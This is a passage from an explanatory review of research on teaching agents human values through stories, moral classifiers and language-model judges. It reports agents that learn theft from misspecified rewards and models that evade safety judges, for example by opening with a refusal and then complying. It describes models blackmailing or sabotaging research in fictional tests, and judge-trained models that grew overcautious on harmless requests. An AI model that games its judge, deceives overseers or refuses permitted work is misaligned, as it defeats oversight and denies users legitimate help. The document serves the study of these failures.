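| Human-derived agent | First fails | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Human-derived agent | Both fail | 8 | 20 | 5 |

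Viewers preferred Quixote to the goal-only agent, choosing it in 74 of 108 comparisons and the goal-only agent in 20. Quixote did well against the human-derived agent only when no examination failed. In that condition the two agents acted identically, and 21 of 33 viewers rated them as equal. The other 12 thought one of the two was more humanlike, so these judgements are quite noisy.

Harrison and colleagues report that all six results are statistically significant at the 5% level. They tested whether viewers spread their answers evenly among the three options. For the comparison with the human-derived agent after one failed examination, the counts of 3, 13 and 9 give a p-value of about 0.048, so changing a single vote could have made the result non-significant. The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but participants gave 2.4 each on average. The preference for Quixote over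 the goal-only agent is large enough that neither problem matters much.

When an examination failed, viewers preferred the human-derived agent by 13 to 3 in one condition and by 20 to 8 in the other. After leaving the clinic without a prescription, this agent kept trying to get one before doing anything else. Quixote went to the bank first and then to the doctor's office. Harrison and colleagues call people's preference for finishing one task before starting another *conceptual locality*. Quixote had no incentive to do this. Its stories allowed the bank visit at either point, so it took the more efficient route.

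The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and suggest that a general rule that favours finishing tasks could make Quixote more humanlike. Viewers may have had other reasons; for example, an agent that goes straight from one doctor to the next could look more worried about its health.

### What "humanlike" measures

The preference for the human-derived agent is very little evidence about harm. According to Harrison and colleagues, the two agents differed mainly in the order in which they ran their errands, and stopping at the bank between two medical appointments harms no one. Making the robot's behavior more humanlike would require a longer route without making anyone safer.

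Harmful behavior can also be humanlike. People steal, push to the front of queues and insult pharmacists, so a robot that did the same might still be rated as very humanlike.

Even the win over the goal-only agent is hard to interpret, because Harrison and colleagues do not describe what that agent did in the replays. They trained it without discounting (γ = 1) and mention no penalty for each step. If there was none, stealing and buying earned the same total reward, and viewers may have rated the agent lower for wandering around the map. If it did steal, viewers judged a thief at least as humanlike as a paying customer in 34 of 108 comparisons.

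## When story-based rewards fail

Quixote's agent behaved honestly in Pharmacy World after the researchers had written the stories and matched every event to an action by hand. Harrison and colleagues then deliberately introduced faults into the tree to see what the agent would do, because ordinary storytellers don't know the agent's world and a language program will miss some matches or make wrong ones.

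### Removing one event

In the first test, they deleted a single event from the tree, trained an agent on what remained, and checked whether its policy was still acceptable by the standard of the stories. It was for most events, but when they deleted "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs", the agent stole.

If the event "withdraw money" is missing from the tree, the agent still needs money, because buying the drug is a later event that earns a reward. It can ask the teller and then withdraw the money, which takes two steps at −1 each, or take the money without asking in one step. In the invented example with a base value of 10, the complete tree made the lawful route worth −1 + 10 = 9. Without the event, the lawful route is worth −2 and the theft −1, so the agent robs the bank and then presumably pays for the drug.

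Deleting a purchase does further damage because going home no longer has to follow one. A thief and a customer then reach the same node and earn the same reward there. Most other deletions don't create such a shortcut. For example, an agent that earns nothing for leaving the house still has to leave it to reach the bank.

Quixote copes with gaps in a story except at three of the 13 events, where the agent can choose between asking for something and simply taking it. Harrison and colleagues tested only one gap at a time, but a hurried storyteller may leave several. They advise setting the reward for a purchase high enough to make up for its extra step. An event missing from the tree has no reward to raise, so they also stress that such events must have correct matches.

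### When "buy" also matches "pick up"

In the second test, a program matched events to actions by similarity of meaning, so one event could match several actions. This was often harmless. For example, "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside and going outside, but the agent can never do both from the same place, so its policy stayed the same. Two matches also caused no trouble if both actions were acceptable.

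But "buy strong drugs" matched both "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs", and picking up the drug without asking is theft. The two labels share most of their words, so a program that averages word meanings will find them similar. Everyday English makes this worse, because people say they are picking up a prescription when they fully intend to pay. (Georgia Tech described the whole errand that way.)

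A thief can now collect the reward for buying. Suppose, for illustration, that each match pays 10 times the program's confidence in it, and that buying needs one extra unrewarded step, asking, which costs 1. Buying wins only if

10 × confidence in "purchase" − 1 > 10 × confidence in "pick up"

so its confidence must be higher by more than 0.1. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.80, buying is worth 7.5 and stealing 8, and the agent steals. With 0.95 and 0.80, buying is worth 8.5, and it pays.

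If the base value is B and the lawful route takes k extra steps, the lawful match needs a lead of more than k/B. With one extra step, raising the base value from 10 to 100 reduces the necessary lead from 0.1 to 0.01. But if the program is more confident in "pick up", a higher base value only increases theft's advantage.

In training, too, the agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to offset the extra step. Harrison and colleagues call Quixote "mostly robust" to multiple matches but don't report how many runs ended in theft. They conclude that rewards need precise tuning wherever an event has an unacceptable alternative. This weakens one of the main reasons to use stories, because a designer who knows enough to tune the reward already knows that picking up the drug is theft and could simply penalise it.

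### Robbery World

In a separate experiment, Harrison and colleagues trained simulated characters using 60 stories by Mechanical Turk workers about how a bank robbery might go. The simulation, Robbery World, has a robber called John, a teller called Sally, and the police. Its 97 possible actions include showing a gun, opening the cash register, pressing the alarm and making an arrest. A single policy chooses actions for all the characters.

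The researchers first trained policies without stories. When any ending earned a reward, the police turned up immediately and arrested John before he had taken anything. When only John's escape with the money earned a reward, he walked in, opened the register, took the money and left without interacting with anyone, although in every story he interacts with Sally or the police. Neither policy was *consistent*, the researchers' term for a policy whose best sequence of actions corresponds to one of the plots used for training.

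With Quixote, they trained for 500,000 episodes. An action that advanced the plot earned 2 multiplied by its similarity to the event, and every other action earned −1. In one run they matched events to actions by hand, and this produced a consistent policy. In the other three, a program did the matching and dropped every event that matched nothing, which sharply reduced the roughly 350,000 plots obtained from the cleaned stories:

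| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without any police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same as with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally his gun at odd moments |

All three policies also counted as consistent, but this is a weak test because the matching program partly determines what the policy has to be consistent with. At 0.8, it found no match for anything the police did, so the plots left out the police and a robbery without them passed. At 0.6, it accepted matches that make no sense. For example, it matched "John sees Sally" to an action, though no action reasonably corresponds to that event. John earned the rewards for many events by showing Sally his gun, and the researchers concede that most people would probably consider this unnatural.

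The base value of 2 would also have been a poor choice for the pharmacy. Buying could never win, because with one extra step the lawful match would need a lead of more than 0.5, and two matches that both pass a threshold of 0.6 can differ by at most 0.4.

The researchers had games and interactive simulations in mind, where a designer may want a convincing bank robber, and the method did quite well for that purpose. But it made John's behavior more harmful. When he cared only about the money, he threatened nobody, and he learned to use the gun from stories. Quixote reproduces whatever its stories treat as normal, which in stories about bank robberies includes armed threats.

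Most of these stories presumably did not portray John favorably, and in one of them he is convicted. In his Science Friday interview, Riedl suggested that a machine should in theory be able to learn from villains, because they tend to be punished. But Quixote has no way to treat an arrest as a punishment. It rewards an arrest that comes next in the plot just as it would any other event.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a similar problem for programs that infer values from behavior. In their example, an agent learns to shoplift because the risk of getting caught is too small to deter it. A second agent that infers its values from the first agent's behavior will learn to shoplift too.

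### A preference is not a rule

The forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* reproduces Riedl's comment that Quixote has not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after emulating its stories.

Other penalties can outweigh this sort of preference. In the invented pharmacy example, an agent at the counter with money and a prescription could earn 15.7 by buying the drug and −2 by stealing it. Suppose there is also a queue that the stories don't mention, and each step of waiting subtracts 1. If the wait takes 17 steps, buying is worth −1.3 and the agent still buys. If it takes 18, buying is worth −2.3 and the agent learns to steal, whereas a rule against theft would apply however long the queue was.

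This may not matter much in a small world where the designer can leave a wide margin, but it matters more when conditions change or when someone asks the robot to explain its behavior. Arnold and colleagues give the example of standing in line. A learner could associate the words with the behavior, but people may also want to know why the robot is in line (to get a ticket) or what the rule is (how a line works). They also point out that calling a nurse and holding someone's hand are different behaviors that can satisfy the same norm of attending to a person in pain. A program that tracks only behavior has trouble detecting what they have in common.

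Arnold and colleagues conclude that machines should represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions. This would make errors easier to find and correct than in Quixote, where the preference against stealing is spread over a very large table of numbers, none of which is labelled "theft". But explicit principles bring back the problem of writing down every rule and exception, and the hybrid they favour combines explicit principles with learning.

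### Whose values the stories carry

When Science Friday presenter Ira Flatow suggested that Riedl was putting his own morals into the robot, Riedl replied that the values come from whoever we choose to tell the stories. Georgia Tech's announcement also quotes him as wanting AI to adopt "the values of a particular society". So he largely accepts the objection. This seems right for manners, since a robot should queue the way local people do, but it is less reassuring where the local custom is to treat some people badly.

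Flatow also worried that a machine trained on television would learn that everything is about shooting. Riedl answered that learning programs pick up what appears most often, and that antiheroes are a small minority of what a society produces. However, stories favour the exceptional, as Riedl himself said, so the most common events in stories may be far from the most common in life. He thought a reader could sometimes infer that an obstacle is probably unusual because a story emphasises it. Quixote can't do this, because it rewards only the events in the story.

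Relying on what is most common also loses minority views. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested language models on finding the morals of stories in several languages. The models' answers were close to typical human interpretations but less diverse than people's answers. A system that used such models to extract values from stories would probably have the same bias towards typical interpretations.

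A designer also cannot easily make up for missing cultures by having a model write the stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) generated 11,800 stories with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols and themes, but overwhelmingly followed a single plot. A robot trained on stories like these would learn much the same conduct in Fiji as in Finland, though newer and larger models may do better.

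### Heroes who break the rules

The Christian Science Monitor raised another difficulty, which is that human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules. Riedl's team avoided this by choosing simple stories. Riedl told WABE in *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that the stories had clear right and wrong answers, and that AI could not yet truly understand novels and films. That was a sensible place to start in 2016, but it does not answer the objection. In slides for an ethics workshop, Harrison (2024) still lists "Black and White Morality" as an issue, this time for a system that extracts morals from comics.

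A trajectory tree can represent some justified exceptions. For example, a story might describe a man who collapses outside a closed pharmacy and a friend who breaks a window to get his medicine. In the tree, "break window" would come after "man collapses", so breaking the window would earn a reward only after the collapse. But if the simulation has no way for a man to collapse, the tree would omit that event and still include "break window", so the agent could earn the reward without an emergency.

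A commenter on the forum post proposed teaching machines as we teach children, with simple moral tales first and morally complicated ones later. The order would make no difference to Quixote, which would build the same tree either way.

### Situations that no story covers

Suppose a customer faints in the pharmacy and no story mentions anything like it. Helping takes extra steps, each with a reward of −1, and brings no reward of its own, so the agent steps around the customer and buys the medicine. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Quixote worked best on jobs very similar to its stories, and that the researchers hoped to extend it. More stories would fill some gaps, but no collection can cover every situation.

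Language models can apply lessons from stories to quite different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied Anthropic models that sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional test scenarios. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly, so they trained a model on new stories about AIs that behaved well. Misconduct in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories did not specifically involve blackmail or the kinds of temptation the tests used. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how it should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

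Examples also worked better when they included reasons. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

This is better evidence for Riedl's general idea than anything from Pharmacy World, although it comes from a company testing its own models, and a 19% blackmail rate is still high. Riedl hoped that stories could replace the missing user manual for being human. Anthropic reversed this by writing something like a manual first and then having a model write stories to fit it.

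### Training stable dispositions

A designer could try to give the agent lasting habits instead of adjusting its rewards for each errand. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue for this approach in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* because they think rules cope badly with ambiguous or changing situations, and a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to game it. They want to train *dispositions*, habits that persist when the incentives, the setting or the other agents change. A researcher could test for these dispositions by reversing the incentives after training and checking whether the agent stays honest.

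One method they recommend is affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a *prior*, a set of probabilities with which a virtuous agent would choose each action. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) gives the example of a prior that favours honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. Training then maximises

expected reward − λ × L

where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's probabilities and the prior's, and λ (lambda) sets how much that difference counts.

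Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an honest and a dishonest action, with a prior that is honest 95% of the time. If dishonesty earns g more reward, the best probability of honesty is 0.95 − g/(2λ), or zero if that is negative. With g = 1, the agent is honest 45% of the time when λ is 1, 90% when λ is 10, and 94.5% when λ is 100. But if g rises to 5 while λ stays at 10, honesty falls to 70% after retraining, and at g = 19 it falls to zero. A large enough gain can therefore override this disposition too, though the designer can raise the gain required by increasing λ.

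Ghasemi and Crowley report no experiments of their own. For this method they rely on a 2023 study by Vishwanath and Omlin, set in a simplified world inspired by the role-playing game *Papers, Please*. The agent's behaviour moved towards the virtuous prior at every probability of arrest tested, and came closer to it as λ increased. This is encouraging, but Ghasemi and Crowley do not report whether an agent trained at one probability of arrest kept its habits when moved to another, as a stable disposition would require. They acknowledge that the study had only one agent and that its results were sensitive to the choice of λ and prior. They also ask whether any such method can avoid reducing ethics to a single number. This method does reduce ethics to a single number, because it subtracts the penalty from the reward.

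A prior could still have helped the pharmacy robot. When the purchase was missing from the tree, theft was better by one step, so g was 1. With λ at 10 and the same prior, an agent facing that single choice would steal one time in ten instead of every time, and otherwise pay. But someone would first have to mark "pick up strong drugs" as the dishonest choice.

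## Learned judges of conduct that guide training

Quixote can guide an agent through a pharmacy errand only after somebody has collected stories about pharmacy errands. Banking and laundry would each require new stories, a new tree and a new set of matches. Riedl, Harrison and their colleagues therefore tried to train one program to tell proper from improper conduct in general, so that it could guide agents on tasks its training didn't cover. Such a program, called a *classifier*, takes a short description of an action, such as "he takes the medicine without paying", and returns a score for how acceptable the action is. When the score guides an agent, the classifier acts as a *judge*.

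### Goofus and Gallant

A classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, but stories rarely state which of their characters' actions are proper. Frazier and colleagues found an exception in *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Its two characters face the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each action can be labeled by which character performs it.

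The researchers took 1,387 sentences only from strips published between 1995 and 2017, because manners have changed since the strip began. They labelled Gallant's actions *normative*, meaning that they conform to society's norms, and Goofus's actions non-normative. They then replaced both names with pronouns, so that a program could not classify a sentence by looking for the word "Goofus".

They trained four classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. Two were fairly small networks, one of them designed to detect positive and negative sentiment. The others, XLNet and BERT, were language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. The researchers also tried all four on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, and on fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Wars*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with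 training on the comic strip alone and then with some extra training on the new material:

| Classifier | Comic strip | *Plotto* | Science fiction | *Plotto*, extra training | Science fiction, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-way network | 68.7 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 73.7 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment network | 75.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 74.8 | 64.6 |
| XLNet | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.1 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 74.1 | 65.0 | 83.8 | 87.4 |

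Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with it only 81.8% of the time, less often than BERT did. BERT had trained on nearly 700 sentences from the same strip and could learn its patterns, so its higher score probably doesn't mean that it judges conduct better than people do.

BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* is less impressive than it looks. The error rates that Frazier and colleagues report imply that about three quarters of the test phrases had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would also have scored about 74%. However, it would have found none of the rarer cases, whereas BERT found about half. For science fiction, the same calculation gives about 63%, which XLNet clearly beat. The labels for these two collections are also doubtful, because the online workers who labeled *Plotto* had to consider whether the behavior would be surprising in context, and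 a wrong act such as forging a friend's signature isn't very surprising in a crime story.

Frazier and colleagues state that their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, values. They suggest retraining it for other societies, which would require a similar source of labelled examples from each one. The classifier also classifies one sentence at a time, so it cannot distinguish a cashier from a thief in "he takes the money". Someone could also swap the labels to train a classifier that prefers Goofus's behaviour.

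### Adding the score to the reward or shaping the policy

A designer can add the judge's score to the reward, which is called *reward shaping*:

new reward = task reward + w × N(a)

Here N(a) is the judge's score for action a, from 0 for unacceptable to 1 for acceptable, and w sets how much the score counts. In policy shaping, the score multiplies the agent's probabilities instead:

new probability of a = P(a) × N(a) / (the sum of P(b) × N(b) over all available actions b)

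Suppose the pharmacy robot can grab the medicine, buy it or go home without it. With a reward of 10 for the medicine and a cost of 1 per step, these courses are worth 8, 5 and −1. The robot has trained for a while on this reward and now usually steals. The judge scores the choice once:

| Action | Task value | Judge's score | Value with w = 5 | Probability before shaping | Probability after shaping |
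|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the medicine | 8 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Buy the medicine | 5 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 9% | 45% |
| Go home without it | −1 | 0.95 | 3.75 | 1% | 5% |

With the added reward, buying has the highest value, so the robot will learn to buy. Policy shaping with the same judge still lets it steal half the time. Squaring the judge's scores would make the shaping stronger, reducing theft to about 10% and raising buying to 80%.

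Buying beats grabbing only if 0.8w is more than 3, so the weight w must exceed 3.75. But if w is above 120, the slightly better score for going home outweighs the reward for the medicine, and the robot never brings any. If the judge scores every step, the robot could also collect reward indefinitely by walking around the shop. With w at 5, a polite step that scores 0.9 adds 4.5 to the reward and subtracts only 1. Subtracting reward for bad actions, without adding any for acceptable ones, avoids this.

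If an untrained robot picks each of the three actions with equal probability, policy shaping immediately cuts its chance of grabbing from 33% to 5%.

However, multiplication cannot change the behavior of an agent that has become certain. If the robot grabs with probability 1, every other action has probability 0 and stays at 0 whatever the judge's scores are. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by taking a weighted average of the agent's probabilities and the judge's.

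Reward shaping also accounts more for an action's consequences than policy shaping does. Suppose the judge rates walking behind the counter, where the robot can reach the medicine, as acceptable. If theft lowers the reward, Q-learning also lowers the value of walking there, so the robot has less incentive to do it. Policy shaping scores the walk by itself, so it has to block the theft when the robot attempts it.

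The two methods differ again when the designer removes the judge. An agent trained by reward shaping keeps what it has learned, while the policy-shaped robot in the example goes back to stealing 90% of the time. Later training could still erode what an agent has learned. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with agents built from language models, using another language model to score their safety and helpfulness separately. Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains.

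### The normative prior in three small worlds

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic-strip classifier to guide agents in three text games. They use *normative prior* to mean a model that biases an agent towards expected conduct before anyone has shown the agent how to behave in its task. Because the classifier takes sentences as input, 50 online workers wrote descriptions of how someone would carry out each action. The researchers kept three descriptions per action, and the game picked one at random whenever the agent acted.

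In Playground World, the agent gets ready for a match and may help or annoy its teammates on the way. In Superhero World, it has to stop a bank robbery. Beating up an informant and shooting the robbers takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms at a post office and loses the reward for one form each time it helps somebody.

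The classifier produces two raw scores, L(norm) for normative and L(non) for non-normative. The researchers compared an agent that received only the task reward with three that used the classifier:

- The first multiplied the task reward by L(norm).
- The second multiplied the task reward by L(norm) − L(non).
- The third used policy shaping, multiplying the agent's raw score for each action by L(norm) − L(non) before turning the results into probabilities.

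In Playground World and Superhero World, all four agents learned to earn the maximum task reward. In Superhero World, the goal-only agent favoured the violent route. Both reward-based agents almost always took the peaceful one, and the policy-shaped agent took it more than half the time.

The order was reversed in Clerk World. The reward-based agents helped almost nobody, while the policy-shaped agent helped far more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the classifier's contribution to the reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. There seems to be a simpler reason in their formulas, which multiply the task reward by the classifier's score. Helping a customer earns no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the score. Adding the score instead, as in the pharmacy example, would have given the agents some reward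 for helping.

Multiplying raw scores also goes wrong when they are negative. Suppose the agent's raw score for shooting is −2 and the classifier's margin is −1, which means disapproval. The product is +2, so the published formula would make shooting more likely. Multiplying probabilities by a score between 0 and 1 doesn't have this problem.

In Story Shaping, Peng and colleagues reward an agent for making its world resemble a story's. The method needs only one story and no classifier. In three games about everyday errands, the agents won 95–100% of the time, as often as agents without a story, but took longer. Getting to work took 16.3 steps on average instead of 7.25 because the example story included a shower and a Pop-Tart. Agents that followed stories about a thief or a thug also won every game, and most viewers could recognise which character they were playing. As with Quixote, agents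 therefore learn whatever conduct the story contains.

### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested judges in much larger worlds. They used 25 commercial text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the places where a player could do something good or bad. Killing a person counts as 3, theft as 2 and trespassing as 1. The games' own scoring is a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert playthroughs were immoral.

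The researchers used these marks only to measure conduct, except in tests of a perfect judge. Their learned judge was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which they had trained on short everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong. The agent used one language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to value them. Whenever the judge's immorality score for a command passed a threshold, policy shaping subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value:

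shaped Q = Q − 10

The agent picks each command with a probability proportional to e^Q. Subtracting 10 from Q multiplies that probability by e^−10, or about 0.00005, before rescaling, which in practice bans the command. For comparison, the researchers also tried reward shaping, with a penalty of 0.5 for each action the judge classified as immoral.

| Method | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
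|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, learned judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping, learned judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |

Policy shaping with the learned judge reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress in the games. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own averages. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average reduction. The agent also behaved better throughout training, which matters if it has to learn somewhere it can do damage.

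The finding that these agents lost almost no performance is limited, because none of them completed even 4% of the games on average. Experts who finished the games accumulated 14.12 points of immorality, partly because some puzzles require bad behavior. A judge that bans bad actions might therefore hurt a skilled player's performance much more than that of a beginner who never reaches those puzzles.

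Immorality was only 0.13 with the perfect judge, so most of what remained with the learned judge came from its mistakes. With reward shaping, immorality was 1.26 even with the perfect judge. The comparison is uneven because any reward above 0.5 outweighs reward shaping's penalty of 0.5, while rewards in the game rarely outweigh a deduction of 10. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

### Language models as judges

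Most recent judges are larger language models that can read an entire record of what an agent did, including events that a single sentence leaves out. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. The agent makes a plan, checks it for danger when it judges this necessary, and then acts or refuses. It attempts each task four times, and a language model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, so its reward from the judge lies between 0 and 3. The agent also receives smaller rewards for correct formatting and smaller penalties for long-windedness.

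A judge that compares records of whole attempts can prefer an agent that refuses a malicious instruction at once to one that follows it and stops halfway, even if both attempts end in the same state. But a comparison has no absolute standard. If the pharmacy robot steals in all four attempts, the judge may still give 3 points to the theft it considers least bad.

The effects differed between models. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones, the harm score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its score on the harmless tasks it accepted rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Most of the reduction in harm came from refusing more, since the harm score on the harmful tasks it did not refuse fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Phi-4 refused 43% of the harmless tasks before training and 19% afterwards, but its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09.

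A judge can also score an agent's reasons instead of its actions. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes agents that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The reward is

game payoff + 0.5 × the judge's score for moral reasoning

where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the score on a scale from 0 to 4. Part of the score depends on whether the reasoning supports the action, since otherwise an agent could give an excellent argument for cooperating and then betray its partner. The researchers did not check the scores against human moral judgements, so a higher score may only show that the agent writes what this judge prefers.

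*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model being trained to judge its own answers. The model checks each answer for ten kinds of harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. An unsafe answer gets a reward of −1, a safe one 1.25, and one that is both safe and friendly 2.5. A harmful answer that the ten checks miss can get the top reward if it is friendly enough.

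### Missed harms

The comic-strip classifier made some strange mistakes in the three small worlds. On average, it rated "shoot robbers" as more normative than not, and it rated "make fun of others" as normative by a wider margin than aiding a customer. Its ratings also depended heavily on wording. Al Nahian and colleagues trained an agent separately with each of the three sets of descriptions for Superhero World. With two sets, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the third it learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones. Only the descriptions had changed, so this kind of classifier can let violence through when it is described mildly.

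Newer judges still miss harms, often with great confidence. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that reads a chatbot's answer and returns the probability that it is harmful. Users of such judges often trust confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. Among 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, Jev rated 30 (11.2%) as safe with at least 93% confidence, so the stronger judge would never have checked them. Requiring 99% confidence cut these misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but sent 63% of all answers to the stronger judge.

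Adding a second judge helps only to a limited extent, because different judges make many of the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of Jev's 30 confident misses. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

Harm through inaction may be particularly easy to miss. People tend to blame harmful omissions less than harmful actions, even when the results are similar. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, notes this bias in discussing language models and argues that a model may look principled because it has learned to avoid anything resembling harm, yet fail when it has to weigh conflicting values. Such a model would probably object to a robot that pushes a customer, but might accept one that steps around a customer who has fainted.

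### False alarms

A judge that rates harmless actions as bad can stop an agent from doing its job. In the three small worlds, the classifier rated "go south" worse than any other action. An agent that needs something from a room to the south may then wander looking for another way there, or never arrive.

The risk grows with the length of the task. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold so that the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless actions in a test set. Suppose a task requires 20 particular harmless actions, and the judge has a 10% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. The chance that it flags none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real games often offer other routes, which may be one reason the agents' progress hardly fell.

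The designer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the judge will then miss more harm. The right threshold depends on what the agent does. For a robot that handles medicine, an unnecessary refusal may itself injure someone.

Agents can become overcautious even when the judge raises few false alarms. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Jev never confidently flagged a harmless answer as harmful. But when they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model's refusals on an over-refusal benchmark rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in another. Refusing reliably earns a high reward on harmful requests, and the model probably learned to refuse requests that only looked harmful as well. Lee and colleagues also rewarded it for answering harmless requests, but this didn't prevent the rise in refusals.

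### Agents that exploit the judge's errors

Mistakes that seem tolerable in a test can become much more serious during training. Suppose there are 100 ways to steal the medicine and the judge misses 11 of them. If the robot picks among them at random, the judge catches 89% of its thefts. Training then lowers the value of the 89 methods the judge recognises, but not of the other 11. If the robot still steals, it uses only those 11, and the judge catches none of its thefts, even though it still recognises 89% of the methods on the original list.

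A robot can learn to evade a judge without knowing that the judge exists, because behavior that avoids a penalty earns more reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) observes that schemes which modify the reward implicitly rely on agents to comply in good faith. Reinforcement learning gives the agent no reason to prefer honest compliance over an undetected violation that earns more.

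Lee and colleagues looked for this effect by using Jev's verdicts to train chatbots, with a reward on harmful requests of

1 − probability that the answer is harmful

This worked fairly well. In the main run with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, harmful answers that Jev passed with high confidence fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests. This share fell in all 11 runs of this kind, though the decrease was statistically significant in only seven. In most runs, however, such answers made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because training more quickly removed the harm that Jev detected. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard benchmark fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in another.

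The result changed when they reduced the same judge's verdict to pass or fail, giving a reward of 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harm that Jev confidently passed then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The model still did better on the harm benchmark than before training, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

A pass-or-fail reward loses useful information. Suppose Jev gives a subtly harmful answer a 5% probability of harm and a harmless one 1%. The graded reward gives them 0.95 and 0.99, so training slightly favours the harmless answer, while a pass-or-fail reward gives both 1. In 92% of the groups of answers to harmful requests, every answer earned the same pass-or-fail reward, so the model learned nothing from comparing them. With the graded reward, this fell to 70–75% of groups.

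Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite in their text adventures. Replacing the yes-or-no threshold with the judge's graded score increased immorality from 1.90 to 2.42 and reduced completion from 3.64% to 3.08%. Their judge was much weaker, scoring 63.4% on a hard test of everyday morality, so small differences in its score were mostly noise. They also used the score to shape the policy rather than the reward. A graded score therefore seems worth using only when the judge is accurate enough for small differences in score to reflect real differences in conduct.

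One run by Lee and colleagues shows how a model can get around a judge. They replaced Jev with an open classifier called WildGuard and used two other models to check the results. According to one checking model, harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the rise began by refusing, then gave the user what they had asked for. The other checking model labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so it was nearly as easy to fool as WildGuard. The rise was significant in only one of two runs, and no person checked these answers.

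Similar problems arise when a model judges its own work. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small language model on moral dilemmas by having it compare its own arguments and reward the better ones. A logic program confirmed that the duties in each dilemma really conflicted, so the model could not win with an easy compromise. The model became more consistent, but its moral judgements did not improve on separate tests, so its consistency was not a reliable sign of good judgement.

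People can check a sample of an agent's conduct themselves, but they also disagree. Two annotators reviewed 200 answers from late in Lee and colleagues' training runs, and the final labels classed as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. The far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. But the annotators had not both called any of these answers harmful, so some of the judges' apparent misses may be answers that reasonable people disagree about.

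## What good conduct costs in task success

The agents of Hendrycks and colleagues made so little progress in their text adventures that a judge could hardly reduce it. Measuring how much good conduct lowers task success requires games in which training clearly improves the score. Pan and colleagues published a collection of such games, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023.

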